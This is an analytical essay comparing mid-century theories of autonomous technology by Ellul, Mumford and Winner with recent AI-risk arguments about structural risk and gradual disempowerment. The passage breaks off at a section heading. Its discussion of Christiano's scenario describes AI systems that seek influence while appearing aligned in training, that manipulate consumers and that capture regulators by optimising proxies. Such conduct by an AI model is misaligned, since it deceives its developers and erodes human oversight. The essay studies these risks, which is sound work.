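# What Theories of Autonomous Technology Anticipated About Structural AI Risk

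## The two bodies of thought and how to compare them

Autonomous technology is the thesis that technological change follows its own course and escapes human direction. Novelists and poets had explored the idea since the early nineteenth century, but its best-known statements as social theory date from the 1950s to the 1970s and are by Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law; Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology; and Langdon Winner, an American political theorist. All three thought that modern societies had built something that nobody was directing. They wrote about factories, bureaucracies, armies, propaganda and state planning, and artificial intelligence was at most a side topic for them.

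Since about 2019, researchers who study AI risk have developed an argument that sounds much like that of the theorists of autonomous technology. They argue that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and governments without any machine rebelling, because at each step somebody gains by handing a task to a machine. This hypothesis is called gradual disempowerment. It is a kind of structural risk, which arises from the incentives and environment in which actors operate rather than from one actor's malice or error. Most of the later writers reached their conclusions without reading the earlier ones, so the similarity needs explaining. The earlier writers may have foreseen part of the later argument, but some of the similarity may come from shared vocabulary, since a phrase like "out of control" fits almost any worry about machines.

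### Three accounts of technology out of control

Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1964) first appeared in France in 1954 as *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*. In it, he defines "technique" much more broadly than machinery, as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in all fields of activity, relative to a society's stage of development. A lathe is part of technique, but so are vocational guidance, propaganda and organised sport, all of which he discusses. Some English versions of his work translate the French word as "technology", as a note in the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* explains. That translation can make him sound like a critic of gadgets.

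Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, defended Ellul's definition against critics who complained that it was too broad to match the ordinary word "technology". He pointed out that by the 1970s English speakers were using that word for tools, organisations, methods and systems, so it covered much the same ground as Ellul's term. He did expect the phrase "absolute efficiency" in the definition to cause trouble.

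Every society has had techniques in the plain sense of regular methods for getting a result, such as striking a flint to make a spark. What changed, for Ellul, was their place in life. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, sets out the contrast: older techniques were few and local, they stayed within narrow areas of life, and people fitted them to purposes that had nothing technical about them. Then, around the end of the eighteenth century, five things happened to coincide. There was a long stock of technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to rearrange, and a clear intention to apply technique. Ellul treated this as happenstance, with no destiny behind it. Once under way, however, modern technique had six characteristics:

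- *Automatism*: when calculation shows that one method is the most efficient, nobody has a choice left to make, any more than people choose whether four is greater than three.
- *Self-augmentation*: each technical solution creates new problems that only further techniques can solve, so technique grows at an increasing pace without anyone deciding that it should.
- *Monism*: the separate techniques form a single whole, and a society cannot keep the uses it likes and discard the others.
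- *The necessary linking of techniques*: each technique creates a need for others, as productive machinery created a need for new commercial methods, then for city planning, then for mass amusement.
- *Universalism*: technique spreads to every country and into every part of life, art included.
- *Autonomy*: as the sum of the other five, efficiency becomes the only standard for technical decisions, and neither politics, economics nor morality sets limits to them from outside.

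Some of these claims are bolder than they look in a list. Under monism, Ellul held that researchers could not have developed nuclear power without first developing the atomic bomb. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a sequence that happened once, during a war.

Ellul's language is also a difficulty, because he constantly writes that technique "requires" or "allows" something, as if it had a will. Heystee warns against taking this literally, because technique exists only where people practise it or machines carry it out. What Ellul describes is better called systemic autonomy, meaning that no person or group steers a technological system although people operate every part of it. On that reading, he has to explain how so many separate human decisions add up to a process that nobody decided on. Automatism explains part of this, since people who choose the efficient method tend to win wars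 and make more goods, and are pleased with the result. The other characteristics mostly describe the process once it is running.

In his last chapter, Ellul considers whether anyone could control the process. "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided", he writes of the technical world. Communists expected history to turn technique into freedom, and humanists such as the philosopher Henri Bergson wanted people to regain control through greater spiritual strength. Ellul dismissed both hopes as idealism. Technicians proposed new machines to mediate between people and their technical surroundings, or a scientific inventory of human needs to guide engineers. He saw these proposals as merely more technique. The process he describes is closed in the sense that attempts to control it either have no effect on it or extend it.

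Mumford's *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970) centres on the megamachine, a large hierarchical organisation in which human beings serve as the working parts. *Totalitarian Technics* (Brosnahan, 2025), an essay that applies Mumford to AI note-taking software in medicine, describes the megamachine as a fusion of human labour and technical apparatus into one system of control. Mumford distinguished such authoritarian technics (Brosnahan's word is "totalitarian"), which impose central control through standardisation and efficiency, from democratic technics, which enlarge what people can do and stay compatible with variety and a human scale. Both have existed, so a society can in principle choose between them, but choosing well would be difficult. In a passage that Winner quotes, Mumford wrote that mankind would need to undergo something like a spontaneous religious conversion,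 after which people would again rank the human personality above machines and computers.

Winner, by contrast, collects versions of the thesis in his own book before he judges it. He uses "autonomous technology" as a label for every view that technology has somehow slipped out of human control, and he finds such views in the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the biologist René Dubos and the philosopher Martin Heidegger, among many others. He admits that the idea is bizarre on its face, but he sees its acceptance by so many level-headed people as a symptom that needs a diagnosis.

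Winner discusses Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, whose memoirs offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejected the excuse, but he found it remarkable that European and American readers had accepted it so willingly. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, had objected to this kind of talk. He wrote that people may be captives, but only of other people, and that the image of a weapons system with a life of its own distracts from the officials who make the decisions. Winner conceded that such objections make a great deal of sense, but he kept to his approach because he thought the usual ways of discussing politics and technology left out some important questions.

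Winner's diagnosis differed from both Ellul's and Melman's. In an extract from the book on the site STS Infrastructures, he calls the prevailing condition somnambulism, or sleepwalking, and distinguishes it from determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society accordingly. He finds sleepwalkers on the left, on the right and in the centre. He argues that modern techniques now legislate the conditions of human life far more than ordinary politics does. He also coined the term "reverse adaptation" for the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means. His last chapter, "Frankenstein's Problem", is named after the maker in Mary Shelley's novel who brings a creature to life and then abandons it. Unlike Ellul, Winner considers the loss of control a political failure, which citizens and governments could have avoided and might still repair by taking responsibility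 for what they have made.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The newer argument began as an objection to dividing the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, a division that was common by 2019. Misuse is unethical use of AI, such as making a fake video of a politician. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects what they do with the technology.

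Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural causes with the outbreak of war in 1914. The European powers planned to move their armies by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this pressure helped turn a crisis of defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. The railways worked as their engineers intended, and nobody needed to misuse them. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example explains what a structural cause would be but does not prove that the railways were one.

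Misuse, accidents and structural risks differ most clearly in what would prevent the harm. Stopping or dissuading the malicious person would help with misuse, and a more careful engineer would help with an accident. A risk is structural to the extent that changing any one person's behaviour would leave it about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the snow moving.

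They give a second case in which the situation shaped the technology. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The case is also at odds with Ellul's view that technical progress shapes economic and political conditions but is not shaped by them, since worries about careers and the market led Uber's engineers to choose the less safe design.

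### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the structural argument its fullest form. They take over the word "alignment", which AI researchers usually apply to a single AI system, and use it for institutions too: an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. They do not claim that existing institutions are just, or that they satisfy everyone. Their case consists of six claims, in this order:

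1. People live with large societal systems, such as governments and economies, which respond to human action and shape the collective future. These systems are fairly well aligned with human preferences at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things maintain the alignment: deliberate human action, such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
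3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people lose some of their power to align them by either route, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for humans, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do and widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the rest. A company can use economic power to influence regulation, for example, and then profit from the regulation.
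6. If the misalignment grows, and especially if it grows in several systems together, humans would probably end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the extreme they could not even sustain themselves.

The argument depends mostly on institutions' reliance on human labour and thought. This reliance contributes to implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's labour, thought and consent. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to give those citizens a voice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would have little reason to if it lived mainly on taxes on the profits of AI. They describe the present economy as one of humans producing for other humans. According to the American figures they cite, wages and other payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent of national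 output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. They also say that implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen its absence. This explains why people might overlook the danger, but the lack of a full historical case of a society that stopped needing its people also weakens the evidence for it.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer through investments or a basic income, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and more economic activity is unrelated to what humans want. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Conventional statistics such as output growth could look excellent in both cases.

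### What counts as an anticipation

An older claim counts as an anticipation only if it describes the same outcome as the newer one and the same mechanism for reaching it. Many sentences in the older books look prophetic beside this argument, but those that match only its outcome are resemblances. Ellul's average worker, for example, leaves a clean, well-regulated workplace, spends the evening at the cinema, and cannot find a point in his adult life at which he made a decision of his own. He has comfort without influence, which is close to relative disempowerment. But he still has a job, which is part of his trouble, whereas in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues people lose influence because nobody needs them to work.

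Another question is whether an older claim includes the conditions under which it holds, since readers need these to tell where to expect the effect. It also matters whether events could have refuted the claim, because one that would have fit any course of events since 1954 gave its first readers very little idea what to expect.

The claim that "technology will escape control" fails on every count. Heystee defines "out of control" as acting against human interests and purposes with no obvious way to bring the technology back in line with them, and argues, following Ellul, that technological society already fits this definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the writers Heystee criticises, worried about a future machine that would surpass human intelligence and pursue ends contrary to ours. The claim covers both fears, although people still operate the technology in Ellul's society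 and a machine outwits them in Bostrom's scenario. It contains no mechanism or conditions. It also can't be refuted, because a believer can treat any successful regulation as a delay.

By contrast, the claim that those who adopt an efficient method displace those who refuse it has a definite outcome, which is that the refusers lose their position through competition. Its conditions are easy to work out. There must be rivals, the method must give an advantage in whatever they compete for, and no agreement or protector may shield those who refuse it. Evidence could also count against the claim, for example if groups under real competitive pressure rejected a plainly superior method for generations and kept their position.

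Both the older and the newer literature claim that competition pushes people to adopt technologies they might otherwise resist. Winner quotes Heisenberg's observation that science and technology had given greater power to the nations where they flourished, so other nations had to take them up even though their traditions did not incline them to. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at all levels to come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist to lose out eventually to those who do not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who similarly thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put it at a disadvantage. Dafoe has also made this kind of competition the core of a general theory of technological change, which he calls military-economic adaptationism.

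The match covers only one step. Heisenberg was writing about nations and about science in general, and a nation that takes up physics to keep pace with its neighbours does not make its own people superfluous by doing so. A few lines after his strongest claim, he adds that the process "has gone far beyond any control through human forces" and suggests regarding it as a biological process on the largest scale. The passage contains one claim that passes the test and another that fails it, so the test has to be applied to individual claims rather than to an author or a book as a whole.

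## Reverse adaptation: when systems change their goals to suit their means

Reverse adaptation is the claim in *Autonomous Technology* that comes closest to describing a mechanism. Winner starts from the ordinary picture of tool use, in which someone wants a result, picks a suitable means, uses it, and judges the outcome against the original goal. He thinks this sequence is the exception in large modern systems. Most people only consume what such a system produces and have no part in setting its goals or choosing its design. The people who work inside it have to keep it running, and they come to value speed, output and efficiency for their own sake, even in parts of life where these standards don't belong. One of his examples is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which treated reading as a matter of words per minute.

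General wishes also become attached to particular equipment. Someone who wants to travel comes to want a car, and then needs roads, fuel and everything else that keeps cars moving. Winner remarks that he votes for the whole network of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, every time he switches on his electric typewriter.

### From planning to the control of goals

Winner argues that the managers of a large technical system will eventually treat its goals as one more input to plan for and shape. Such a system has many parts that depend on one another and on outside conditions such as fuel supplies, customers and laws. Because so much money is at stake, managers can't leave those conditions to chance, and they try to control whatever the system depends on. At first, this serves the purpose the system was built for. But that purpose is also an outside condition, and voters or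 customers could change it. To managers, that possibility is a source of uncertainty, much like an unreliable supplier.

He writes of "the system" as if it did all this itself, but he explains that he means a large aggregate of people and equipment, in which the people still think and act. He lists five patterns, in this order:

1. The system controls the markets that matter to its operations. Following Galbraith, Winner describes companies that buy up their suppliers, use their size to dictate prices, or fix prices and quantities far ahead by contract.
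2. It controls or strongly influences the politics that supposedly regulates it. Railways, oil companies and public utilities all did so, but Winner finds the best examples among public agencies, such as the US Army Corps of Engineers.
3. It seeks a "mission" to match its technological capabilities, usually because it has achieved its original purpose or outlived it.
4. It propagates or manipulates the needs that it also serves, through advertising, product design and promotion.
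5. It discovers or creates a crisis to justify its own expansion. The usual crises are a threat, such as a rival's new weapons, and a shortage, such as a lack of fuel.

Winner's example of mission-seeking is NASA after the Moon landings. The agency proposed a space shuttle, a new type of aircraft, expeditions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies on asteroids. These projects had little in common, but Winner heard the same argument for each, that the country should not let its aerospace team fall apart. Los Angeles, Seattle and Houston needed the industry too, so its survival could pass for a national need. He hypothesizes that if society depends on a system, and the system depends on finding a new purpose, that purpose will win support whatever its value to society.

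That claim is too strong even for his own examples. He lists the SST, the American supersonic airliner project, as a similar case, but Congress stopped funding it in 1971, six years before his book came out. Nobody has built the asteroid colonies either. An organisation's need for work may get a proposal onto the agenda, but legislators can still reject it.

When an organisation announces a crisis such as a shortage, Winner allows that the shortage may be real and does not accuse the organisation of lying. But the organisation often holds nearly all the information, so outsiders can see that there is a shortage but are rarely in a position to ask what caused it or what else could be done about it. Winner says that the five patterns are not universal and that the ordinary sequence of ends and means still occurs. He claims only that reverse adaptation will matter more as large systems spread.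 He does not argue that it is inherently wrong, though he later warns that politics of this kind tends to weaken the processes by which a society chooses its course. He also suggests a test, working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending follows each model, but he did not carry it out.

### A utility that gains from its own growth

Winner thought some of the most interesting cases combine several patterns. He called it "double reverse adaptation" when power companies spent millions advertising luxury electrical appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis. The way American states regulate electricity prices gives companies a motive to promote something they say is running out.

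Regulators let a utility charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a set return on the money invested in its plant. Suppose the permitted return is 10 per cent and the capital costs the company 7 per cent. On an extra $100 million of plant, it collects a return of $10 million a year, pays $7 million for the capital and keeps $3 million. But the regulator is unlikely to approve new plant if demand is flat, so the company profits from raising demand as well as meeting it. An advertising campaign that gets households to buy enough appliances to justify the extra plant is worth up to $3 million a year to the shareholders.

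The 10 per cent is realistic. S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026) reports that regulators authorised an average return on equity of 9.84 per cent for American electric utilities in the first half of 2026. That return applies only to shareholders' money. If the company borrows half of the $100 million and customers cover only the interest on it, the company still gains $1.5 million on the other half, which gives it a reason to build.

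Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, had modelled this kind of incentive fifteen years before Winner's book. In their model a monopoly has revenue R, labour costs wL, and capital K, each dollar of which costs it r a year. Its profit is R − wL − rK. The regulator does not let the return on capital, (R − wL)/K, rise above a limit s, which is higher than r. When the company is at the limit, R − wL equals sK, and therefore

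profit = sK − rK = (s − r)K.

With s at 10 per cent and r at 7 per cent, the company makes three cents for every dollar of capital and can earn more only by having more capital. It will therefore use more plant and less labour than the cheapest way of producing the same output requires.

Averch and Johnson also found that the company has an incentive to expand into other regulated markets, even at a long-run loss there. Suppose it invests $100 million in a second market and earns only $5 million a year there, $2 million less than the capital costs. The new plant raises the whole company's permitted return by $10 million a year. If its old customers will pay higher prices, the company can collect the other $5 million from them and end up $3 million better off. It may also drive out rivals that could have served the second market more cheaply. This looks much like Winner's search for missions,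 since the company takes on new work because the work requires plant. But the owners' goal is still profit, and pursuing it this way undermines the regulator's goal of cheap and reliable service.

The model proves less than the example may suggest. The lecture note *The Averch-Johnson Effect* points out that the regulated company need not produce more than an unregulated monopoly would. It could also buy overpriced or useless equipment, which adds to its capital without adding to its output. The model's demand curve is fixed, so the advertising campaign is not part of Averch and Johnson's result. Regulators can audit investments, and a company has some reason to keep costs down between price reviews. The lecture note calls the evidence for excess capital broadly suggestive, but warns that different types of plant are hard to compare.

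More recent evidence is firmer. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) used a large database of the formal reviews in which regulators set utility prices. They found that permitted returns on equity were significantly above several benchmarks for the cost of capital. Companies timed their requests for review so that returns rose quickly when the cost of capital rose and fell slowly when it fell. They also found that each extra percentage point of return was associated with 2 to 4 per cent more capital assets, or $200 million to $400 million for a company with $10 billion of assets. This fits the simple arithmetic of the example better than it fits the formal model, in which, according to the lecture note, the distortion gets worse as the permitted return falls towards the cost of capital.

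Data centres, many built for AI, have now brought American utilities new demand they did not have to advertise for. Duke Energy, Southern, American Electric Power and several others significantly raised their five-year investment plans when they reported results for the end of 2025, according to S&P Global. PowerLines (2026), an American non-profit concerned with utility regulation, complains that the rules still reward capital spending rather than operational efficiency. It adds that growing demand could lower everyone's bills if utilities spread their fixed costs over more customers, so growth that benefits the company need not harm the public.

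E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy report, counts at least 38 new tariffs for very large customers between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. They are meant to make these customers pay the costs they cause and to protect other ratepayers. This is evidence that regulated companies do not always control their regulators. However, the tariffs mainly settle who pays for new infrastructure, and the utility still has its reason for wanting to build.

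### Proxies, goals and the people who judge them

The utility example makes it easy to confuse three things. People may pursue a measurable stand-in for what they want, which AI researchers call optimising a proxy. They may drop the original goal and adopt another. Or they may change the people who judge whether the goal was good and whether anyone has met it.

All three could arise in another of Winner's cases, the College Board tests that American schoolchildren took for university admission. Pupils spent much of their last year at school practising for multiple-choice papers that a computer would mark. They were optimising a proxy, and their teachers could still regard good writing as part of education even though the papers did not measure it. But an official of the testing organisation said teachers were also warning that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests did not require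 it, which would be a change of goal. If those pupils later became parents who judged schools by test scores, the judges would have changed too, and few people would be left to complain about the writing.

The first half of *What failure looks like*, a widely read post by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), is mainly about proxies. Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A campaign can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping those that work, but it can't use this method to help him find out whether he *should*, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Similarly, a police force can reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any crime. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between progress on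 these goals and progress on those that are harder to measure, because it can try an enormous number of strategies.

In Christiano's account, people at first notice when a proxy fails and replace it with a better one. As the world becomes more complicated, fixing proxies becomes too difficult for human reasoning, so people hand that work to machine search too, again with an easily measured objective. Companies that began by delivering value to consumers, as measured by profit, end up manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. People may sense that something has gone wrong but may never agree that it has. He says that in the short term this would not look very different from corporate lobbying against the public interest.

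Winner also lists manipulated consumers and captured regulators, but he and Christiano explain them differently. In Winner's account, managers interfere with markets and politics to protect a large organisation from uncertainty. Christiano's account requires only a measure and a powerful search for ways to raise it. An AI system that maximised electricity sales might discover that talk of shortages sold more electricity, and it would spread such talk whether or not the company's survival was at stake. On this point, Winner's patterns resemble Christiano's but do not anticipate them. His remarks on school tests come closer, because there the measurement itself causes the harm, but he had no equivalent of a machine that searches for better ways to score.

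The second half of the post is closer to reverse adaptation. Christiano observes that some patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, tend to expand their own influence. He fears that training could produce influence-seeking AI systems, because performing well in training would help such a system gain influence, and its developers would then find it hard to distinguish from a system that had the goals they intended. Winner also describes organisations in which growth has replaced the original purpose. He attributes this to people who don't want their organisation dismantled, whereas Christiano attributes influence-seeking to a selection process that rewards it regardless of what anyone wants.

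In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, doubted that the slow decline could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and to undo things like social media feeds that maximise clicks. If they had lost the power to undo them, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano thought it most likely that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's first case assumes that people would still want to undo the damage. Winner's idea of reverse adaptation gives a reason to question that assumption, because users who had come to want the feed as it was would not ask an AI system to change it.

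Winner refuses to call manufactured needs false, because a man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does feel the need. But he argues that the need isn't autonomous, since it exists largely because a producer needed it to exist. To the objection that human needs have always depended on what was available, he replies that nobody in earlier periods stimulated them so deliberately or with so much planning. That is plausible, though he doesn't measure it. The origin of people's needs matters for the AI argument because consumer choice and voting can correct an economy or a state only to the extent that people's preferences don't simply come from that same system.

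Kulveit and colleagues make a different claim, that AI may follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do. This claim takes the incentive as given. The rule that pays a utility $3 million for every $100 million of plant is the same whoever runs the company. Human managers exploit it imperfectly, since some dislike waste and others miss opportunities. An AI system told to raise the return could examine every possible investment and date for a price review. Nobody's goal would have changed, but the company would pursue its goal more effectively.

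Winner can explain why nobody repairs the rule. The companies that gain from it have influence over the regulators, and the customers have learned to want more of the product. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect companies that replace people with AI to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of doing so. Both the outcome and the mechanism are the same in the two accounts, since organisations that depend on public consent spend their resources on producing it. Winner anticipated this part of the argument and gave some of its conditions, such as great size and a near-monopoly of the relevant information.

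### Whether interest-group politics explains it all

A political scientist might reply that all of this can be explained without a theory of technology. The utility's shareholders gain $3 million at its customers' expense, and few customers protest because each loses very little. Critics can name the beneficiaries, as Melman thought they should. The same explanation fits another of Winner's examples, in which Standard Oil spent millions fighting anti-pollution laws. Marxists would add that the beneficiaries belong to the ruling class. On either view, the remedy is to change the rules or who makes them.

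Winner answers that his theory supplements these accounts. But he also makes the bolder claim that whoever is in control, whatever their class or interests, will have to take roughly the same steps to maintain and expand the technical systems. In principle, one can test this by replacing the beneficiaries and seeing whether the steps change.

Winner's test case is Russia after 1917. On the eve of the October Revolution, Lenin imagined a society in which every member would learn to govern, although he accepted that modern industry needed the strictest discipline. In 1918 he wrote about the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who had analysed workers' movements to make them more productive. Lenin called the Taylor system a combination of refined brutality and great scientific achievement. Although the capitalists were losing power, he wanted Russia to study their system, teach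 it and adapt it to its own ends. This only partly supports Winner. Rapid growth in production had been a goal of the revolution since Marx and Engels's *Communist Manifesto*, so Lenin did not have to acquire it from the factories. The new government also had enemies to fight and an economy to rebuild, which would have pushed almost anybody towards the most productive methods available.

NASA and the Army Corps of Engineers are better evidence that an organisation doesn't need a profit motive to go looking for work, because they have no shareholders. But they have employees, contractors and cities that depend on them, and an interest-group account can include all of these.

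That account explains the school tests less well. Computer marking saves somebody money, but no organised group gains from pupils who can't write, and an official of the testing organisation himself passed on the teachers' warning. The goal was changing because teachers and pupils were adapting to the tests. Interest-group theories also tend to start from what each group wants, while Winner asks how the group came to want it. Reverse adaptation therefore helps to explain cases where goals or judges change, but adds little to the explanation of lobbying and market control.

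The same distinction applies to AI companies. A company that pays lobbyists to stop a law, or gives money to candidates who oppose it, is defending its interests, however much it spends. It would be reverse adaptation if the company kept redefining its purpose to suit the data centres it had already paid for, or if voters came to judge AI policy by measures that the companies had supplied. Political spending could be heavy in either case, so spending totals don't show which is happening. It would be more informative if the company changed owners and kept making the same demands of government.

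## Humans as parts of the system, and humans as replaceable

Winner's power companies advertised and lobbied because they needed customers to buy electricity and voters to put up with the rules. They would have had no reason to do so if those people's choices made no difference. Mumford and Ellul also wrote mainly about systems that can't run without people, and they objected to how these systems use and reshape the people in them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about almost the opposite case, in which large institutions no longer depend on people. This is the deepest difference between the two bodies of thought, although Mumford was less consistent about it than his theory suggests.

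### A machine made of people

Mumford meant the word "machine" in "megamachine" literally. In *The First Megamachine*, he borrowed the nineteenth-century engineer Franz Reuleaux's definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that works under human control to transmit motion and perform work. He argued that the gangs that built the Egyptian pyramids met this definition, although their parts were bone, nerve and muscle. They had ramps and levers but no pulleys, and he estimated that 100,000 men supplied about 10,000 horsepower. His argument doesn't depend on the number of men, which comes from the Greek historian Herodotus and which archaeologists now think is far too high.

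Two other organisations connected the king to the building site. Priests supplied the astronomy and the religious reasons for obeying him. They kept their knowledge secret because people who saw its errors would have stopped believing it was infallible. Officials collected the taxes, drafted the workers and passed the king's orders down to the overseers. The ideal official initiated nothing, since local knowledge or pity could only distort the command.

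The king punished disobedience with torture, mutilation or death. Mumford explained in the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967) that force was not enough, because work on that scale needed at least the passive consent of the whole community. Belief in a divine king supplied that consent. This made the arrangement powerful but fragile, because if the king lost a war or people lost their faith in him, the chain of command broke and the workforce fell apart. Mumford's example is the revolt that broke up Egypt "soon after" the great pyramids. Current chronologies put nearly four centuries between the two, so the arrangement lasted longer than his wording suggests.

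Modern governments and companies rarely use mutilation to enforce obedience, and Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, explained people's compliance as a bargain he called a "magnificent bribe". Each member of society may have food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that even privileged minorities once seldom enjoyed. In return, people must ask only for what the system provides and take it in the amounts that suit the system. Mumford did not deny that the goods were real. He thought the bribe worked because it fulfilled one democratic promise, that everyone should share in society's goods, and so made the loss of self-government easy to overlook. In the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1970), he wrote that the modern megamachine had partly replaced punishments with "rewards, or seeming rewards".

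In *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, Loeb argues that the bribe becomes blackmail once most people have accepted it. People join a social network because it offers them something, but later they stay because leaving would cut them off from friends and news. By then, each user depends on the network much more than the network depends on any one user, though the company would still be in trouble if all its users left together.

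### Fitting people to the machine

Ellul paid more attention than Mumford to what happens inside the people who obey. He used the term "human techniques" for methods that act on people directly, including education, the organisation of work, vocational guidance, propaganda, amusement and sport. *Technique and Control*, a book about his sociology, says these techniques aim to adjust people's thoughts and behaviour so that they can thrive in a technical environment. The techniques meet a real need, because that environment puts people under strain.

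In the passages reprinted in *Excerpts from Ellul's “Human Techniques,” The Technological Society* (2024), Ellul says that each specialist deals with only a fragment of a person, so nobody has to intend the overall result. A film director works on an audience's feelings and a biologist on an embryo, and each can honestly deny any plan to shape the whole person. Specialists who have measured how people work, eat and learn can describe a normal type. Nobody is absolutely obliged to match it, but anyone who doesn't will be at a disadvantage when competing with someone who does.

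Ellul's main example is the assembly line. New workers often feel uneasy and want to leave, but they need the wages and fear unemployment, so they make themselves adjust. When pollsters later ask about the work, the workers say they are satisfied, and the idea of a change frightens them. Ellul concludes that the work has depersonalised them. He may be right about some of them, but if complaints and contentment are both taken as evidence of harm, no survey answer could count against him. A better test would be whether workers stay when they have a real choice, for instance because they have savings or other job offers.

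In Ellul's account, other specialists then apply human techniques, whose purpose is to make the disadvantages of other techniques unnoticeable. He describes a brutal police force that makes arbitrary arrests and frightens everyone. Reformers replace it with one that keeps complete files on every citizen, so officers can find anybody they want and seldom need violence. People stop being afraid of the police but can no longer evade them.

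In all of these accounts, people remain part of the system. Ellul expected human beings to go on steering their machines but to lose their individuality. Brosnahan has recently raised the same worry about doctors, fearing that AI note-taking could turn them into operators if hospitals use the time it saves to push more patients through. These doctors would lose part of their art but keep their jobs. In one passage Ellul predicts that a fully technical world will have no place for "whole categories of men", but he means people who can't adapt, and those who adapt well are safe. Adapting well won't protect anyone if an AI system can do the job more cheaply than any person, so the passage resembles the newer argument about replacement but doesn't anticipate it.

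### How being needed protects people

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain implicit alignment in the economy. People in rich countries can reliably buy a cup because farmers, scientists, drivers and baristas all benefit from helping to supply it. These workers don't have to care about the customer, because they respond to the customer's money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. Labour therefore both produces goods and gives ordinary people the income that makes producers respond to their wants.

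If AI systems did the work instead, wages would no longer supply that income. Kulveit and colleagues use two American figures to show how much depends on it. They put consumer spending at 70 per cent of national output, close to the roughly 68 per cent in current data. Their other figure, a steady 60 per cent for labour's share, needs qualifying. The Penn World Table, one of the datasets they cite for a century of stability, begins in 1950. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for private business show labour's share of output falling since about 2000, and it is now below 60 per cent. That fall began long before AI could do office work. Consumer spending didn't fall with it, because people also spend pensions, benefits, investment income and borrowed money.

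A made-up example illustrates a much larger fall in labour's share. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year and workers receive 60. AI then raises total income to 1,000, of which workers receive 100. They are two-thirds better off, but they now control 10 per cent of the economy's income instead of 60 per cent, and a company deciding what to produce would pay more attention to whoever spends the other 900.

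Governments depend on people in more ways than companies do. They tax people's work, which gives them a reason to keep citizens educated and productive, and they rely on most citizens to pay and obey without constant force. Even dictators need soldiers and police, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, this restrains rulers in two ways. Soldiers may overthrow a government that badly mistreats the population they come from, or let others overthrow it, and individual soldiers may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic rulers had to invest in schooling and the rule of law.

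They see a similar limit on harmful ideas. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, because it needs living people to believe it and pass it on. If AI systems could write and spread its ideas, an ideology could survive much more damage to its human believers.

Rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or other outside sources rather than from taxes on their citizens' work, are the closest existing test. Kulveit and colleagues report that citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Norway is a counterexample, although it already had a strong parliament and tax system when it found oil. Political scientists still dispute how much oil contributes to authoritarian rule elsewhere. The analogy also covers only part of the argument. An oil-rich ruler still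 needs people to serve as soldiers and officials, but a government with automated security forces could do without many of them too, so rentier states might understate the danger.

### Two views of the same dependence

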